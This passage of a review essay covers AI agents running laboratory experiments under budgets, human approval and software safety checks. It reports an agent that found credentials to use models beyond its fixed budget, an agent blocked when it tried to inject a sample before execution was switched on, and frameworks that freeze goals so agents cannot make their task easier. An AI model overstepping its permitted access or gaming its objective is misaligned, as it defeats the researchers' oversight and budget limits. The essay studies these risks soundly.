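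The number of experiments a planner runs also depends on the charge for each one and on how the goal is worded. If extra experiments carry no charge and the goal is to find as many hits as possible, the planner will keep running them until it has no samples left that might be hits. This could occupy the laboratory's robot for a year, even though the goal is limited to the task. If the goal is to find five hits, the planner gains nothing from running more experiments after the fifth hit. A charge for each experiment also limits the number, as it did for the catalyst optimiser, which stopped after fourteen.

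The same reasoning applies to a controller that can extend its own run or write code. An agent that can add a command to its own software, as Zhu and colleagues' agents did, can reduce the access gap, and a planner will do so when the gain exceeds the effort.

### What agents could control in 2026

In most of the 2026 work, agents decide how to spend a budget while people or outside software set the total. A few agents can also extend their own tools.

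Robinson, Padhy and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Resource Allocation for Batch Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization in Autonomous Materials Discovery*, tested an agent with very little control. In simulated searches for new alloys, a language model decided how many of the five experiments in each batch should explore and how many should exploit what the system already knew. The researchers cut the budget or the time partway through some campaigns, and the model could adapt to the cuts but not reverse them. In one set of campaigns, a version told to explore mainly when progress stalled went from 1.37 exploratory experiments per batch to 0.59 after a budget cut, while a version with more freedom hardly changed. Both versions allocated experiments differently from a fixed rule.

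In *DrugTargetWorld* (Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues, 2026), agents search artificial medical records for proteins that cause heart disease, and they can spend simulated money on simulated experiments to check their candidates. A cell test costs $150,000 but misses delayed effects. A "knockdown", which suppresses a protein and follows the results for five years, costs $400,000. With $450,000, an agent can afford three cell tests or one knockdown. Every purchase reduces the remaining budget and no action increases it, so the total is still fixed, although the agent has to plan around what is left.

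Software that shares out laboratory time can make an agent's budget depend on its behavior, even if the agent can't buy anything. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) proposes a scheduler that divides scarce measurements among competing agents. Agents with a high enough estimated success rate get their full quotas first, and the estimate uses their results so far. An agent that plans only its current campaign would still treat its quota as fixed, but one that plans across several campaigns could gain by choosing experiments that improve its record, for example by starting with ones that are likely to succeed.

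*LAP* (2026), a proposed standard for communication between agents and instruments, gives agents a more direct way to obtain resources. In its worked example, a research agent looking for a more stable solar-cell material reserves a synthesis robot and an X-ray instrument for two hours each. Nobody else can use them during that time, so the agent's choices affect other people's experiments. A person must still authorise the hazardous heating step, and the approval covers only that exact task.

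Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Building Labs*, go furthest in letting agents create their own tools. Researchers give the system a scientific goal, and it works out which capabilities the laboratory lacks and tries to build them. In one case, a robot learned to open the drawer of an instrument designed for human hands. In another, the system found that a stirring device had nothing to hold the vials in place, so it designed a holder, 3D-printed it and installed it with a robot arm. People approve the plans and can stop the work at any time. Bai and colleagues have not yet measured whether repeated rounds of building reduce the human effort that new tasks need.

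Once a new skill works reliably, their system saves it as an ordinary script with fixed steps and checks. The language model takes over again only when something unexpected happens. A general agent can therefore gain the missing access once, and a much narrower controller could then use the saved script. The goal rewarded wider access, but it didn't require a general agent to control every later experiment.

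When an agent can write code, it is harder to keep its tools from extending its budget. Meng and colleagues set a fixed budget, but in one run, which they stopped and excluded, the agent found credentials that let it use other models without drawing on that budget. In Liu and colleagues' real laboratory campaign, the agent had a limit of 20 injections, which a researcher, rather than the agent, raised to 30.

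## General agents and specialised optimisers in the laboratory

An agent that writes code or builds tools can sometimes close an access gap that an optimiser can't. But a controller mostly chooses the next experiment, and a laboratory has little reason to replace a cheap optimiser that already does this well. Several groups have tested general language models against specialised methods on the same experiments and budget, and another compared a language model with a team of chemists.

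### Matching a colour

Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a deliberately simple task in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*. A robot mixes red, yellow and blue food colouring with water to a total of 250 microlitres, and an instrument measures how strongly the mixture absorbs light at three wavelengths. The goal is to match the readings of a target mixture. For each of three targets, one campaign used a Bayesian optimiser and another used Claude Opus 5, a general language model. Each campaign tested 48 mixtures over about four hours without human help.

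| Target | Mixtures the optimiser needed | Mixtures the agent needed | Optimiser's final error | Agent's final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 | 0.0055 | 0.0030 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 | 0.0040 | 0.0081 |
| 3 | no match in 48 | 11 | 0.0292 | 0.0100 |

A match means that all three readings came within the instrument's measurement error. The agent reached a match before the optimiser every time. On target 2, though, the optimiser finished with half the agent's error, so a laboratory that planned to use all 48 mixtures might have preferred the optimiser for that target.

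Each controller ran only one campaign per target, so luck could explain much of the difference. The optimiser started each campaign with 12 random mixtures, while the agent started with an equal mixture of the four liquids and then tried each liquid alone. Excluding these opening mixtures, the optimiser needed 9 and 22 mixtures for the first two targets and the agent needed 5 and 18, so the gap on each shrinks from 11 mixtures to 4. This correction doesn't account for the optimiser's poor result on target 3, where it settled on a narrow range of reds.

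Qin and colleagues labelled the ingredients x and the readings y and never told the agent that the task involved dyes, so its success didn't come from knowing about colour. The agent wrote its own code, fitted straight lines and several kinds of curve to the readings, and checked the measurements for drift. It never used the Bayesian optimisation software it had available.

In dilute mixtures, absorption rises roughly in proportion to the amount of each dye, so a controller can learn most of what it needs from a few well-chosen mixtures. A specialist who knew this could have given the optimiser better first experiments and a simpler model. The agent worked out both for itself, and the three campaigns cost $20.83. It may therefore be a better substitute for the person who sets up the optimiser than for the optimiser.

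### Chemists against a language model

Yeow, Xiao and colleagues at the University of Liverpool set a harder problem in *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*. They searched for mixtures that produce hydrogen when light shines on them. The controller could choose from 25 ingredients, including light-absorbing materials, a platinum salt and several surfactants (soap-like substances). A mobile robot carried the vials between stations in batches of 16.

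The language model GPT-5.1 chose the first 23 batches. Starting from the same data, a team of chemists and the model then each had ten more batches, or 160 experiments. The researchers ran the model's ten-batch search twice. They then made the best mixture from each search 15 more times, which guards against a lucky measurement.

| Search | Hydrogen, micromoles per hour | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
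| Chemists | 126 | 8 |
| Model, one run | 117 | 17 |
| Model, other run | 103 | 15 |

The chemists' mixture was 8 per cent better than one of the model's two mixtures and 22 per cent better than the other. The smaller difference may be due to chance, since two equally good mixtures with this much scatter would show a gap that large about one time in thirteen. The experiment also had only one team of chemists, and another team might have done better or worse.

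The chemists spent 34.65 person-hours on their ten batches. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) puts the model's reasoning time at about one hour and its experimental throughput at twice the chemists'. The paper's own system has a language model set up and supervise a separate Bayesian optimiser. A gain of 8 per cent is well worth 35 hours for a catalyst that a company will use for years, but a laboratory that screens a new reaction every week might accept the weaker catalyst to save time.

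Yeow and colleagues kept a log of the model's mistakes, which is more informative than the final scores. In the longest-lasting mistake, the model treated the platinum salt as pure platinum, although it is only about 40 per cent platinum by weight, so the mixtures contained less of the metal than the model calculated. The chemists raised the amount of platinum solution step by step, and the three mixtures they chose to retest at the end had three to four times as much as the best early recipe.

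The model also learned that more platinum helped. By batch 29, however, its summary of the campaign had reverted to the old amount, which spoiled the batches that followed. The researchers reran the last four batches with new instructions, and the old amount came back in two of them. Yeow and colleagues attribute the reversion to the model's limited context window and to failures of its data-analysis tool. The same tool had failed earlier in the campaign, and the model had submitted a batch identical to the previous one.

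Other problems came from the limited data the model received, which was one number for each measured gas peak. The researchers could see the peaks splitting, which meant that the best mixtures were producing more hydrogen than the detector could measure, so they cut the time under the lamp from 60 minutes to 15. They also saw that a surfactant called SDS changed the physical state of the mixture, so they tried two related surfactants that weren't on the model's list. One raised the output of the best early recipe from 93 to 108 micromoles per hour. A better model with the same inputs could not have detected the splitting or the change in the mixture, and no model could have chosen a surfactant that the robot didn't have.

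### Where chemical knowledge helps

The dye experiment deliberately removed the agent's background knowledge. In most chemistry, ingredient names are informative, and a language model's training data includes text about the ingredients. If the chemist in the catalyst campaign adds five solvents to the action set, a basic Bayesian optimiser treats them as five unrelated labels. A language model may already have learned that two of them behave alike and that a third tends to destroy the catalyst.

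MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, measured how much pre-trained knowledge helps language models optimise chemical reactions. They used six sets of reactions for which other chemists had already measured the available combinations, so a controller could "run" an experiment by looking up its result. They compared 18 language models with six versions of Bayesian optimisation. Each controller ran 20 campaigns of 20 experiments each.

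The leading models matched or beat the optimiser on the five sets with a single objective. Their advantage was largest where there were many ingredients to choose from and fewer than 5% of combinations worked well. One of the five sets is weak evidence, because choosing at random came close to the best possible result. The optimiser outperformed the models on the sixth set, where the controller had to raise one product and suppress another.

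The models also did well on one set that was recent enough to be unlikely to be in their training data, so recall of published results probably doesn't fully explain their performance. Some models wasted experiments by repeating combinations they had already tried, which the optimiser's software prevents.

A chemist can also give an optimiser chemical knowledge by describing each ingredient through its molecular properties. In these tests, doing so improved results on one set and worsened them on two others. It also requires someone to decide in advance which properties to include, a decision the language models did not need.

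MacKnight and colleagues still recommend Bayesian optimisation for continuous settings, multiple objectives and unfamiliar chemistry. The dye task was continuous, and as unfamiliar as Qin and colleagues could make it, yet the agent won. Claude Opus 5 is newer than any model in the reaction study, and it could write and run code, whereas the earlier models had to pick the next experiment by reading a list of results. Nobody has separated the effects of these two differences, but the ability to run code seems likely to matter for a curve-fitting task.

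### Do language models use the results?

A controller can do well in a campaign without learning from it. A language model with prior knowledge of which solvents usually work can make twenty good guesses without using any of the measured yields. The robot would still wait for the model's next choice, but the loop would not really be closed, because the results would not affect those choices.

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested for this by scrambling the experimental results. The agent's task was to find genes that affect a trait of a cell, such as how much of an immune signal it produces. In each of five rounds, it picked 128 genes from a list of more than 18,000. One version of the agent saw the true results, and another saw results that the researchers had randomly reassigned among the genes. An agent that learns from its experiments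 should do much worse with the scrambled results.

The agent did no worse when its results were scrambled. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it found an average of 53 hits across five datasets with true results and 54 with scrambled ones. Two small open models showed the same pattern. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the models were choosing from prior knowledge alone.

They also found that standard statistical methods did better than the small models on almost every dataset. Claude found more hits than either statistical method on three of the five datasets, even though it was apparently learning nothing from feedback, but on another dataset a statistical method found 148 hits to Claude's 59. Good guesses can help more than feedback when a campaign lasts only five rounds.

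The models in that study came from 2024 or not much later, and had no tools. *Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same question with a larger set of gene searches. These were CRISPR screens, in which scientists alter many genes to see which changes affect a chosen trait. In 20 screens held back for testing, each controller had ten rounds of 100 genes. The score is the number of hits divided by the number expected from random choice, so a score of 1 means no skill.

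Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.71 when it saw its results and 4.38 when it didn't. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, scored 4.00 and 3.65. The newer models therefore do use results, but not very much. The share of Gemini's advantage over random choice that depended on feedback was

(4.71 − 4.38) / (4.71 − 1) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 per cent. For GLM-5.1 it was 12 per cent. The rest came from what the models knew before the first experiment.

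The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Gupta and colleagues scrambled the results, which gave the models false information, while the newer study only withheld them. A model that relied on feedback should therefore have done worse in Gupta and colleagues' test than in the newer one. They found no loss, which is good evidence that the older models weren't using the results. The newer models do use them, although the difference is only a third of a point.

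The Liverpool campaign contains stronger evidence that a language model can learn from a long run of experiments. Yeow and colleagues restarted GPT-5.1 twenty times from the beginning and twenty times from batch 24, and recorded the 320 mixtures that each set of restarts proposed. The best early recipe's combination of ingredients appeared in two of the 320 mixtures proposed from the beginning. It appeared in 194 of those proposed from batch 24, and all twenty of those restarts proposed it. The model couldn't have picked that combination so consistently from reading alone, because it rarely picked it when it had the same reading but no results.

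The platinum episode shows that the model could also lose what it had learned. A Bayesian optimiser avoids this because it refits its statistical model to all the data at every step, so it still uses the results of batch 28 when it plans batch 30.

### A controller trained on past experiments

Edwards and colleagues at the biotechnology company Genentech also built a specialised controller, AssayFormer. It is a neural network that learned from 1,349 earlier screens how to use the results so far to choose what to test next, whereas ordinary Bayesian optimisation starts each campaign from scratch.

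The network takes a short description of the screen and a list of the genes already tested, each marked as a hit or a miss. It scores every remaining gene, and the 100 highest go into the next batch. In the last stage of training, the network ran complete ten-round campaigns. The reward counted only the hits it found beyond those of a reference version that wasn't given the results, so the network gained nothing from genes it would have picked without them.

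In one test screen, AssayFormer had the results for 300 genes, of which 24 were hits. The next batch it chose contained 11 more hits. When the researchers hid the results and had it choose that batch again, its selection contained seven.

| Controller | Hits relative to random choice |
|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation fitted to each screen separately | 2.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.81 |
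| AssayFormer | 4.83 |
| Gemini for three rounds, then AssayFormer | 5.67 |

On its own, AssayFormer only tied with the best general model. By another measure it was slightly behind, finding 23 per cent of all the hits in a screen while GPT-5.6 Sol found 25 per cent. The language models did well in the early rounds and then levelled off, while AssayFormer started more slowly and kept improving as results accumulated.

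Edwards and colleagues therefore had a language model choose the first three batches and AssayFormer choose the rest. This combination found about 17 per cent more hits than AssayFormer alone, and it worked equally well when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced Gemini.

This result counts against the simplest version of claim 3. A general model easily beat an optimiser that started from scratch, but the best arrangement used the model only for educated guesses in the first three of ten rounds, then switched to a program that can only rank genes. A laboratory that followed this evidence would use a general model without giving it control of the whole loop.

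However, few laboratories have 1,349 earlier campaigns to learn from. AssayFormer's score more than doubled as the number of training screens rose, with no sign of levelling off. A chemist starting on a new reaction may have only three earlier campaigns, and a language model may be the only controller trained on anything relevant.

### One plate at a time

A laboratory can also let the language model adjust a specialised predictor while a fixed rule picks the experiments. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, Zeng and Luo (2026) tested several such arrangements on 36 existing sets of protein measurements. Each protein in a set differs from the original by one amino acid, and the aim is to learn which changes improve the protein. Each campaign began with 96 measurements, one laboratory plate, and added 96 more in each of six rounds.

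A small statistical model predicted how good each untested variant would be. Claude Opus 5 could change how that model was trained, which features it used and which variants to measure next. The software kept a change to the predictor only if it improved predictions on data already collected. One outcome was how many of the best unseen variants appeared among the predictor's top 96.

| Who adjusts the predictor | Who picks the measurements | Best variants recovered |
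|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Random choice | 34.9% |
| Nobody | Fixed rule, μ + κσ | 38.3% |
| Nobody | Language model | 37.7% |
| Language model, every round | Language model, every round | 39.1% |
| Language model, once at the start | Language model, once at the start | 39.0% |
| Language model, every round | Fixed rule, μ + κσ | 40.6% |

Letting the language model pick the measurements gave no detectable benefit over the fixed rule, the same simple score that the catalyst optimiser used. Six rounds of advice were no better than one. The language model did help when it adjusted the predictor and the rule chose the measurements.

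Zeng and Luo's main planned test measured a different outcome, how well the predictor ranked all the unseen variants. Giving the language model control of everything did no better on that measure than making random changes of similar size, and significantly worse than letting the model adjust the predictor while the measurements were chosen at random. When the model adjusted the predictor, using the fixed rule instead of random measurements helped the predictor recover more of the best variants but made it rank the whole set less well.

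In this case the model did better work with less authority, at least on ranking. The comparisons other than the main test were exploratory, the differences were small, and the campaigns were short. But the study suggests that a laboratory might have a reason unrelated to safety to keep a general model in a narrow role.

### How quickly these results age

Language models improve faster than laboratories can publish tests of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tracked experimental taste across 20 models released since 2023. Experimental taste is how well a researcher designs experiments and draws conclusions once the problem is fixed. A researcher who matches an expert's score using half the computing time has twice the expert's taste.

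The tests are eight open-ended problems in AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best attempt on each problem as a baseline. The leading models' efficiency relative to that baseline doubled about every 14 months until December 2025. Since then it has doubled about every three months, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.7 to 5 months.

GPT-5.1, the model in the Liverpool experiment, dates from just before the faster trend began. If the same pace applied to laboratory chemistry, a model one year newer would need about a sixteenth of the experiments. Nobody has shown that it does, and there are strong reasons for doubt. In AI research an experiment is a program, so the model can read everything that happened, and the companies that train these models have a strong incentive to make them good at AI research.

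Newer models will probably make fewer of the Liverpool mistakes that came from losing track of old batches or misreading a chemical formula. The detector problem is different because the information never reached the model. Fixing it would require the laboratory to pass on the full trace or point a camera at the vials, and both are decisions about what the model can access.

The comparison with specialised controllers may also shift, but it is hard to say in which direction. A better language model would improve AssayFormer's opening guesses too, and more past screens would make it better at using the results.

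### What laboratories install

A laboratory's choice of controller depends on its staff as well as on performance. Connecting an optimiser to a new instrument usually takes a programmer who also understands the statistics, and many laboratories don't have one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports that self-driving laboratories increasingly use language-model agents as the interface to their software, manuals and protocols, because they then have to write less software for each task. The review warns that these agents must be more reliable than models that only produce text, because a wrong command can damage equipment or waste scarce material.

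Qin and colleagues also count reduced set-up work as an advantage of their agent. Bai and colleagues gave agents a related job that people otherwise have to do, re-engineering a self-driving laboratory for each new kind of experiment. The Liverpool chemists' 35 hours are a third example of labour that a general model can save. These savings would attract a laboratory even if the general model chose experiments no better than an optimiser.

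The table sets some of the new systems beside two of the older ones.

| System | Sets the goal | Chooses the experiments | Sets up the apparatus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robotic chemist (2020) | Researchers | Bayesian optimiser | Researchers |
| A-Lab (2023) | Researchers | Software trained on published recipes, then a second algorithm | Researchers |
| Dye-mixing robot (2026) | Researchers | Bayesian optimiser or Claude Opus 5 | Researchers |
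| Liverpool catalyst search (2026) | Researchers | GPT-5.1 or chemists | Researchers |
| Self-building laboratory (2026) | Researchers | Agents | Agents, after people approve the plans |

The way experiments are chosen has changed most. In 2020 and 2023 the controllers were programs that could only choose experiments, and by 2026 they include models that can also write essays and software. People still set the goals in every case. Researchers also fixed the number of experiments at 48 in the dye campaign and 160 in the Liverpool campaign.

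Companies' general models have also run experiments in cloud laboratories, which do work for remote customers. Möller and colleagues cite a project by Smith and colleagues that connected GPT-5 to one of these laboratories for six rounds of experiments to improve protein production outside living cells.

Of the three senses of drift, these systems most clearly show the move toward more general controllers. The evidence for wider authority is weaker and comes here mainly from the self-building laboratory. None of the systems shows signs of goals beyond its task.

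### Is the agency imported?

The recent history of laboratories suggests that AI companies built general models mostly for other purposes, such as writing software and answering questions, and that laboratories then adopted them. This differs from the argument for drift, in which a specialised system becomes more general because its work rewards generality.

The Liverpool laboratory, for example, connected GPT-5.1 to its mobile robotic chemist instead of developing the robot's ten-variable optimiser into something that could read papers and propose hypotheses. Andrew Cooper, the senior author of the catalyst study, had also helped build the robot. A small program containing no chemistry turned the model's recipes into the plain-text files that the robot's software already used, so that software needed no changes.

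If agency arrives this way, models should get better at laboratory work without any laboratory training them for it. The record so far fits this. In the gene searches, Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no sign of using results, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used them a little. As far as outsiders can tell, neither company needed a CRISPR screen to produce the change. The comparison is loose because the tasks and tests differed.

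Specialised controllers should also stay specialised as they improve. AssayFormer is the best test case because its builders rewarded it over whole campaigns for using feedback, which is roughly the pressure that the argument for drift describes. It became much better at choosing genes and coped well with kinds of trait missing from its training, scoring 4.59 compared with 4.83. Making the network almost 40 times larger brought little benefit, so at this scale the task did not favour a bigger, more capable controller.

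This evidence is limited because AssayFormer only outputs a list of scores for genes, so it couldn't have started ordering reagents however strongly its training rewarded that. But AssayFormer and the small network that learned non-myopic search do show that a narrow design can absorb much of the pressure to plan and learn.

The imported-agency view faces two good objections. First, it explains where general controllers come from, but they are still general. A laboratory that replaces an optimiser with Claude has a more general controller, and someone worried about drift may not care that Anthropic trained it for other customers. Second, the laboratory's own needs were also part of the reason for the switch, since it wanted to save set-up time and use chemical knowledge that its optimiser lacked. On this account, the pressure described in the argument for drift is real, but it affects what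 laboratories buy and connect more than what their systems become.

The other objection is that the separation may not last. *PUDA* (2026), a software layer through which agents operate laboratory instruments, records every command and result. Its developers suggest that these records could later be used to train AI models by reinforcement learning, while the hardware would still run only commands that people have reviewed. Periodic Labs has built part of its business on a similar idea. Edwards and colleagues have already tried a small version, using simulated campaigns to train an open language model with 27 billion parameters. Its score rose from 2.65 to 3.69, still below the best models without this training. If companies did this at scale, laboratory loops would help to shape the general models, and laboratories would contribute to the models' agency as well as receive it.

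Keeping one laboratory's tasks narrow won't make the next general model less capable, because the laboratory had almost no part in making it. It does control which tools the model can use. In the dye experiment, Claude Opus 5 was far more general than the optimiser but had hardly any more authority, because it had only two tools, one for running code in an isolated workspace and one for proposing the next mixture.

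Qin and colleagues next want to give the agent access to the robot's programming interface, so that it can design new physical procedures during a campaign. The model could stay the same, but its action set would grow from four volumes of liquid to anything the robot's arm can do.

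## Can human-set goals and reviewed steps hold as loops speed up?

If an agent can design new robot procedures during a campaign, as Qin and colleagues intend, a laboratory has to decide which procedures a person will check before the robot runs them. Gwern predicts, on economic grounds, that laboratories will give up such checks once the delay becomes expensive. The expense depends on how long each experiment takes and what the person has to approve.

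### Three kinds of review

Under step approval, a person approves each experiment before it runs. In the catalyst campaign, the chemist would see settings such as "80 °C, 2 per cent" on a screen and press a button to approve them, for each of the twenty experiments. Under campaign approval, she agrees once to the campaign limits, including the ranges of temperature and loading and the total of twenty experiments, and the controller chooses freely within them. Under intervention by exception, she steps in only when an alarm sounds or a result looks wrong.

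Laboratories can have people approve a whole campaign of experiments and then intervene only when something goes wrong. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes a night at A-Lab, where each result feeds the next experiment with nobody in the room. If a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the work stops and a sleeping graduate student gets an email and a Slack message. The student can log in from bed, look through the lab's cameras and try to fix the problem.

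Alarms of this kind catch mechanical failures. They would not have caught the doubtful identifications in A-Lab's 2023 results, because the robots were working normally.

### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose an experiment takes t minutes, a review takes r minutes, and the next experiment can't start until the review is finished. The share of output that the laboratory loses is

r / (t + r)

Adding a five-minute review to each 15-minute measurement cuts the laboratory's output from four measurements an hour to three. The same review before a five-day synthesis adds less than 0.1 per cent to the total time.

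The table applies the formula to a range of experiments. The times for the four faster ones come from *La Agente Óptima* (Müller and colleagues), Liu and colleagues, and *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (Reed, Daly and colleagues, 2026).

| Experiment | Approximate time | Output lost to a five-minute review |
|---|---|---|
| Contact angle of a droplet | 1 minute | 83% |
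| Setting up a magnetic resonance instrument | 8 minutes | 38% |
| Chemical analysis of one sample | 15 minutes | 25% |
| Flow-chemistry reaction | 1 hour | 8% |
| Slow synthesis | 5 days | 0.07% |

A 15-minute loop also loses 32 measurements if no reviewer is available for eight hours overnight. With five-minute reviews during the other 16 hours, daily output falls from 96 measurements to 48. A five-day synthesis has a one-in-three chance of finishing while the reviewer is away, in which case it waits four hours on average. The expected delay is 80 minutes, or about 1 per cent of the synthesis time.

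Reviews can save time too, by stopping experiments that would have been worthless. If a fraction p of the proposals is worthless and the reviewer catches them all, step approval pays for itself when

p > r / t

Reviewing proposals for the 15-minute measurement is worth the time only if at least a third of them are worthless, while for the five-day synthesis one in 1,440 is enough. If a bad measurement would also put the instrument out of action for two days, review is worth the time when about one proposal in 580 is that bad. A laboratory with a fast loop therefore has good reason to keep step approval for hazardous operations but little reason to keep it for routine ones.

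The pressure to drop step approval is strongest in chemical analysis, instrument calibration, liquid mixture testing, and any research in which the experiment is a computer program. It is weak in slow synthesis and in most work with living cells or animals. Batching reduces it, since a plate of 96 compounds needs one approval instead of 96.

### One approval for a whole campaign

Liu and colleagues tested campaign approval on a real instrument and published the results in November 2026. Chemists had prepared 28 small wells by hand, 24 combining six oxidant systems with four strengths and four serving as controls. The aim was to find the well that produced the most 4,4'-dimethylazobenzene, an orange-type dye compound. The agent's job was to choose a well, have the instrument separate and weigh the molecules in it, interpret the result and choose the next well.

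The agent could not send commands to the instrument. It could only submit requests, which had to pass several layers of software:

1. Software around the agent compared the request with the approved limits and made sure that nobody had switched off execution or triggered the emergency stop.
2. A database service confirmed that the sample existed and belonged to the right project, then opened a record for the measurement.
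3. A service on the instrument's own computer reserved the instrument and checked the measuring method, the queue and the state of the machine.
4. A final check looked at whether the run had actually started.

When a request failed, the agent received an error message explaining why. The researcher had four controls. A single approval covered the objective, the measure of success, the method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the permitted wells. The researcher could also turn off the switch that let the agent act at any time, cancel the agent's current action, or trigger an emergency stop.

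The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them, all in the first 52 minutes. Most of the 12 were scheduling conflicts, such as requests for wells already in the queue or clashes with another session using the instrument. The case most relevant to the agent's authority came when it tried to inject a sample before the researcher had switched on execution. The software blocked the attempt, and the agent then posted a request in the shared workspace. Most of the 465 calls never involved the instrument, so 12 in 465 does not measure how often the agent tried to overreach.

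The longest period without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. If each step had needed approval, the laboratory would have made about 13 fewer submissions that night. That is well under half of the 33 runs the instrument could have completed at 15 minutes each, the time Liu and colleagues assumed in their later simulations.

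After about 20 minutes, the researcher decided that the agent should measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign record, outside the approval step. The researcher was entitled to make the change, the agent had no permission to change the limits, and the campaign used exactly 20 injections. Still, a limit that people bypass this quickly because the software is inconvenient could easily become a formality.

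Because the researcher had asked for every well, the agent decided only the order and which measurements to repeat. The live campaign therefore tested the permissions better than it tested the agent's judgement. It also left both stop controls untested. The emergency stop is designed to block new submissions and prevent finished results from waking the agent, but an injection already under way would continue. Liu and colleagues also did not test a campaign in which a warning sign pauses the work until a person decides what to do, although intervention by exception depends on such pauses. None of the checks screens for chemically dangerous experiments.

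Liu and colleagues used replays to test the agent's choices under budgets from one injection to 28. The agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection. Under the tighter budgets, it went first to the wells it expected to be informative. With 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in sequence and reached the best one at its 21st.

Only one campaign had the 28-injection budget, so this could be chance. The behavior would be sensible if the campaign were certain to finish, since the order of measurements doesn't affect the final ranking when the agent measures everything. But a researcher who approved a large budget as a precaution, expecting the agent to stop early, would wait three times as long for the best result. In these replays, 12 injections were always enough to find the best well and rank all six oxidant systems. The person who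 sets the budget therefore needs to know whether the aim is a quick answer or full coverage.

### A language model in charge of an optimiser

Müller and colleagues divided the work differently in La Agente Óptima, a system they described in September 2026. A language model turns the scientist's objective into a program, and the program runs an ordinary Bayesian optimiser, which chooses most of the experiments. The language model runs again when something needs interpretation or repair. The optimiser's role is narrow, but the language model decides how to set up the search and what counts as data.

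One campaign looked for a mixture of water, ethanol and the surfactant SDS whose droplets would meet a surface at an angle of 65° ± 1°. The operator approved each small step of the work. The agent wrote a program that recorded every failed experiment as an angle of 180°, the worst possible result. When the optimiser proposed 60 per cent ethanol, which the equipment could not mix, the program entered 180°. The optimiser's next eight suggestions were all below 20 per cent ethanol.

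Two later failures occurred because a backlight had shifted slightly and the camera software lost the outline of the droplet. Both mixtures contained 30 to 36 per cent ethanol, close to the best results so far, but the program recorded both as 180° and steered the search away from a promising region.

The operator had approved one repair, which lowered the ethanol limit but kept the 180° rule. The agent later identified the rule as the problem and proposed treating failed measurements as missing data. With the operator's approval, it started a new campaign from the 18 valid results. The best angle improved from 71.4° to 67.8°, still outside the target, and the agent concluded that these two ingredients probably couldn't reach 65°.

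Approving each increment did not protect the campaign because the error was in a rule that applied to all of them. To catch it, the operator would have had to read the program or ask what it did with a failed measurement. The agent never learned about the backlight because the experimentalist, who had found the cause, did not report it during the campaign.

In the second campaign, the agent optimised a light-driven reaction in a flow reactor over five days. The best yield rose from 30.0 per cent in the six opening experiments to 58.8 per cent by the 21st of 23. A campaign that people directed on the same equipment reached 70.9 per cent after 50 experiments. It spent more on consumables overall, but had already reached 63.9 per cent by the time it had spent as much as the agent.

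People still made several of the decisions in this campaign. A technician had to certify the layout of the vials before the chemistry could start, and the operator changed the objective partway through, from a balance of yield and greener conditions to yield alone. The equipment was busy for 34 hours and idle for 94. Preparing hardware took 45 of the idle hours, and most of the other 49 were at night. At the campaign's pace, those 49 hours could have fit more than 30 further experiments. A laboratory in this position would gain far more from running safely at night than from shortening its daytime reviews.

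### Limits that software can check

*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a framework in which software checks safety limits without waiting for a person. It borrows the idea of an operating domain from self-driving cars, where the term means the conditions in which a car may drive itself. In a laboratory, let x be the current state, including temperatures, pressures, the positions of robots and the stock of materials. The operating domain is the set of states in which

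cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every limit i

For a catalyst reactor with a maximum of 120 °C, one of these functions would be the temperature minus 120. At 110 °C it equals −10, which is allowed, and at 130 °C it equals 10, which is not.

The framework simulates the whole operation before running it, rather than checking only the settings an agent requests, because a reaction can overheat on its way to a safe final temperature. In one illustration, an agent plans to add all the catalyst at once, and the simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C. The software rejects the plan, and the agent revises it to add the catalyst drop by drop over half an hour.

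Software can make such checks without taking a reviewer's time, which removes much of the pressure to drop them. But the checks cover only hazards someone has written down, and the simulation is least reliable for new reactions, which are often the reason for doing the research. *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that fixed limits confine a laboratory to conditions it already understands. It recommends research on limits that widen with experience, so the boundary would eventually move in this framework too.

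The framework also defines levels of autonomy. At level 1 a person approves each step, at level 2 a person watches continuously, and at level 3 the system works alone inside its operating domain with a person on standby. A laboratory would move from level 2 to level 3 after completing enough operations without an incident, typically hundreds, and would drop back automatically after an incident.

A few hundred operations without an incident are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. A system with a 1 per cent chance of an incident in each operation would still complete 300 without one about one time in twenty. In a 15-minute loop, which makes 96 measurements a day, that rate would mean roughly one incident daily. Such a loop could complete 300 operations in just over three days, while a single line of five-day syntheses would need about four years. The fields with fast loops, which have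 the most to gain from dropping step approval, would therefore also qualify soonest for wider limits, under a standard that may be too low for them.

### Campaigns without a fixed end

Reed and colleagues, physicists mostly at the University of Maryland, let some campaigns run until the agent judges the goal met or the researcher stops it, with an optional time limit. The researcher first approves the goal, the measure of success and the plan. The framework then freezes the goal and the scoring program so that the agent can't make its task easier by changing them.

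In one campaign, an agent had to set up an uncalibrated magnetic resonance instrument and make its frequency readings as precise as possible. The researchers gave it safe ranges for the equipment and an eight-step procedure that left out the settings. A fixed program was meant to reject any experiment that omitted a required setting or went outside its range. The agent ran 151 experiments unsupervised in 20.8 hours. Reviewing each one for five minutes would have added more than 12 hours.

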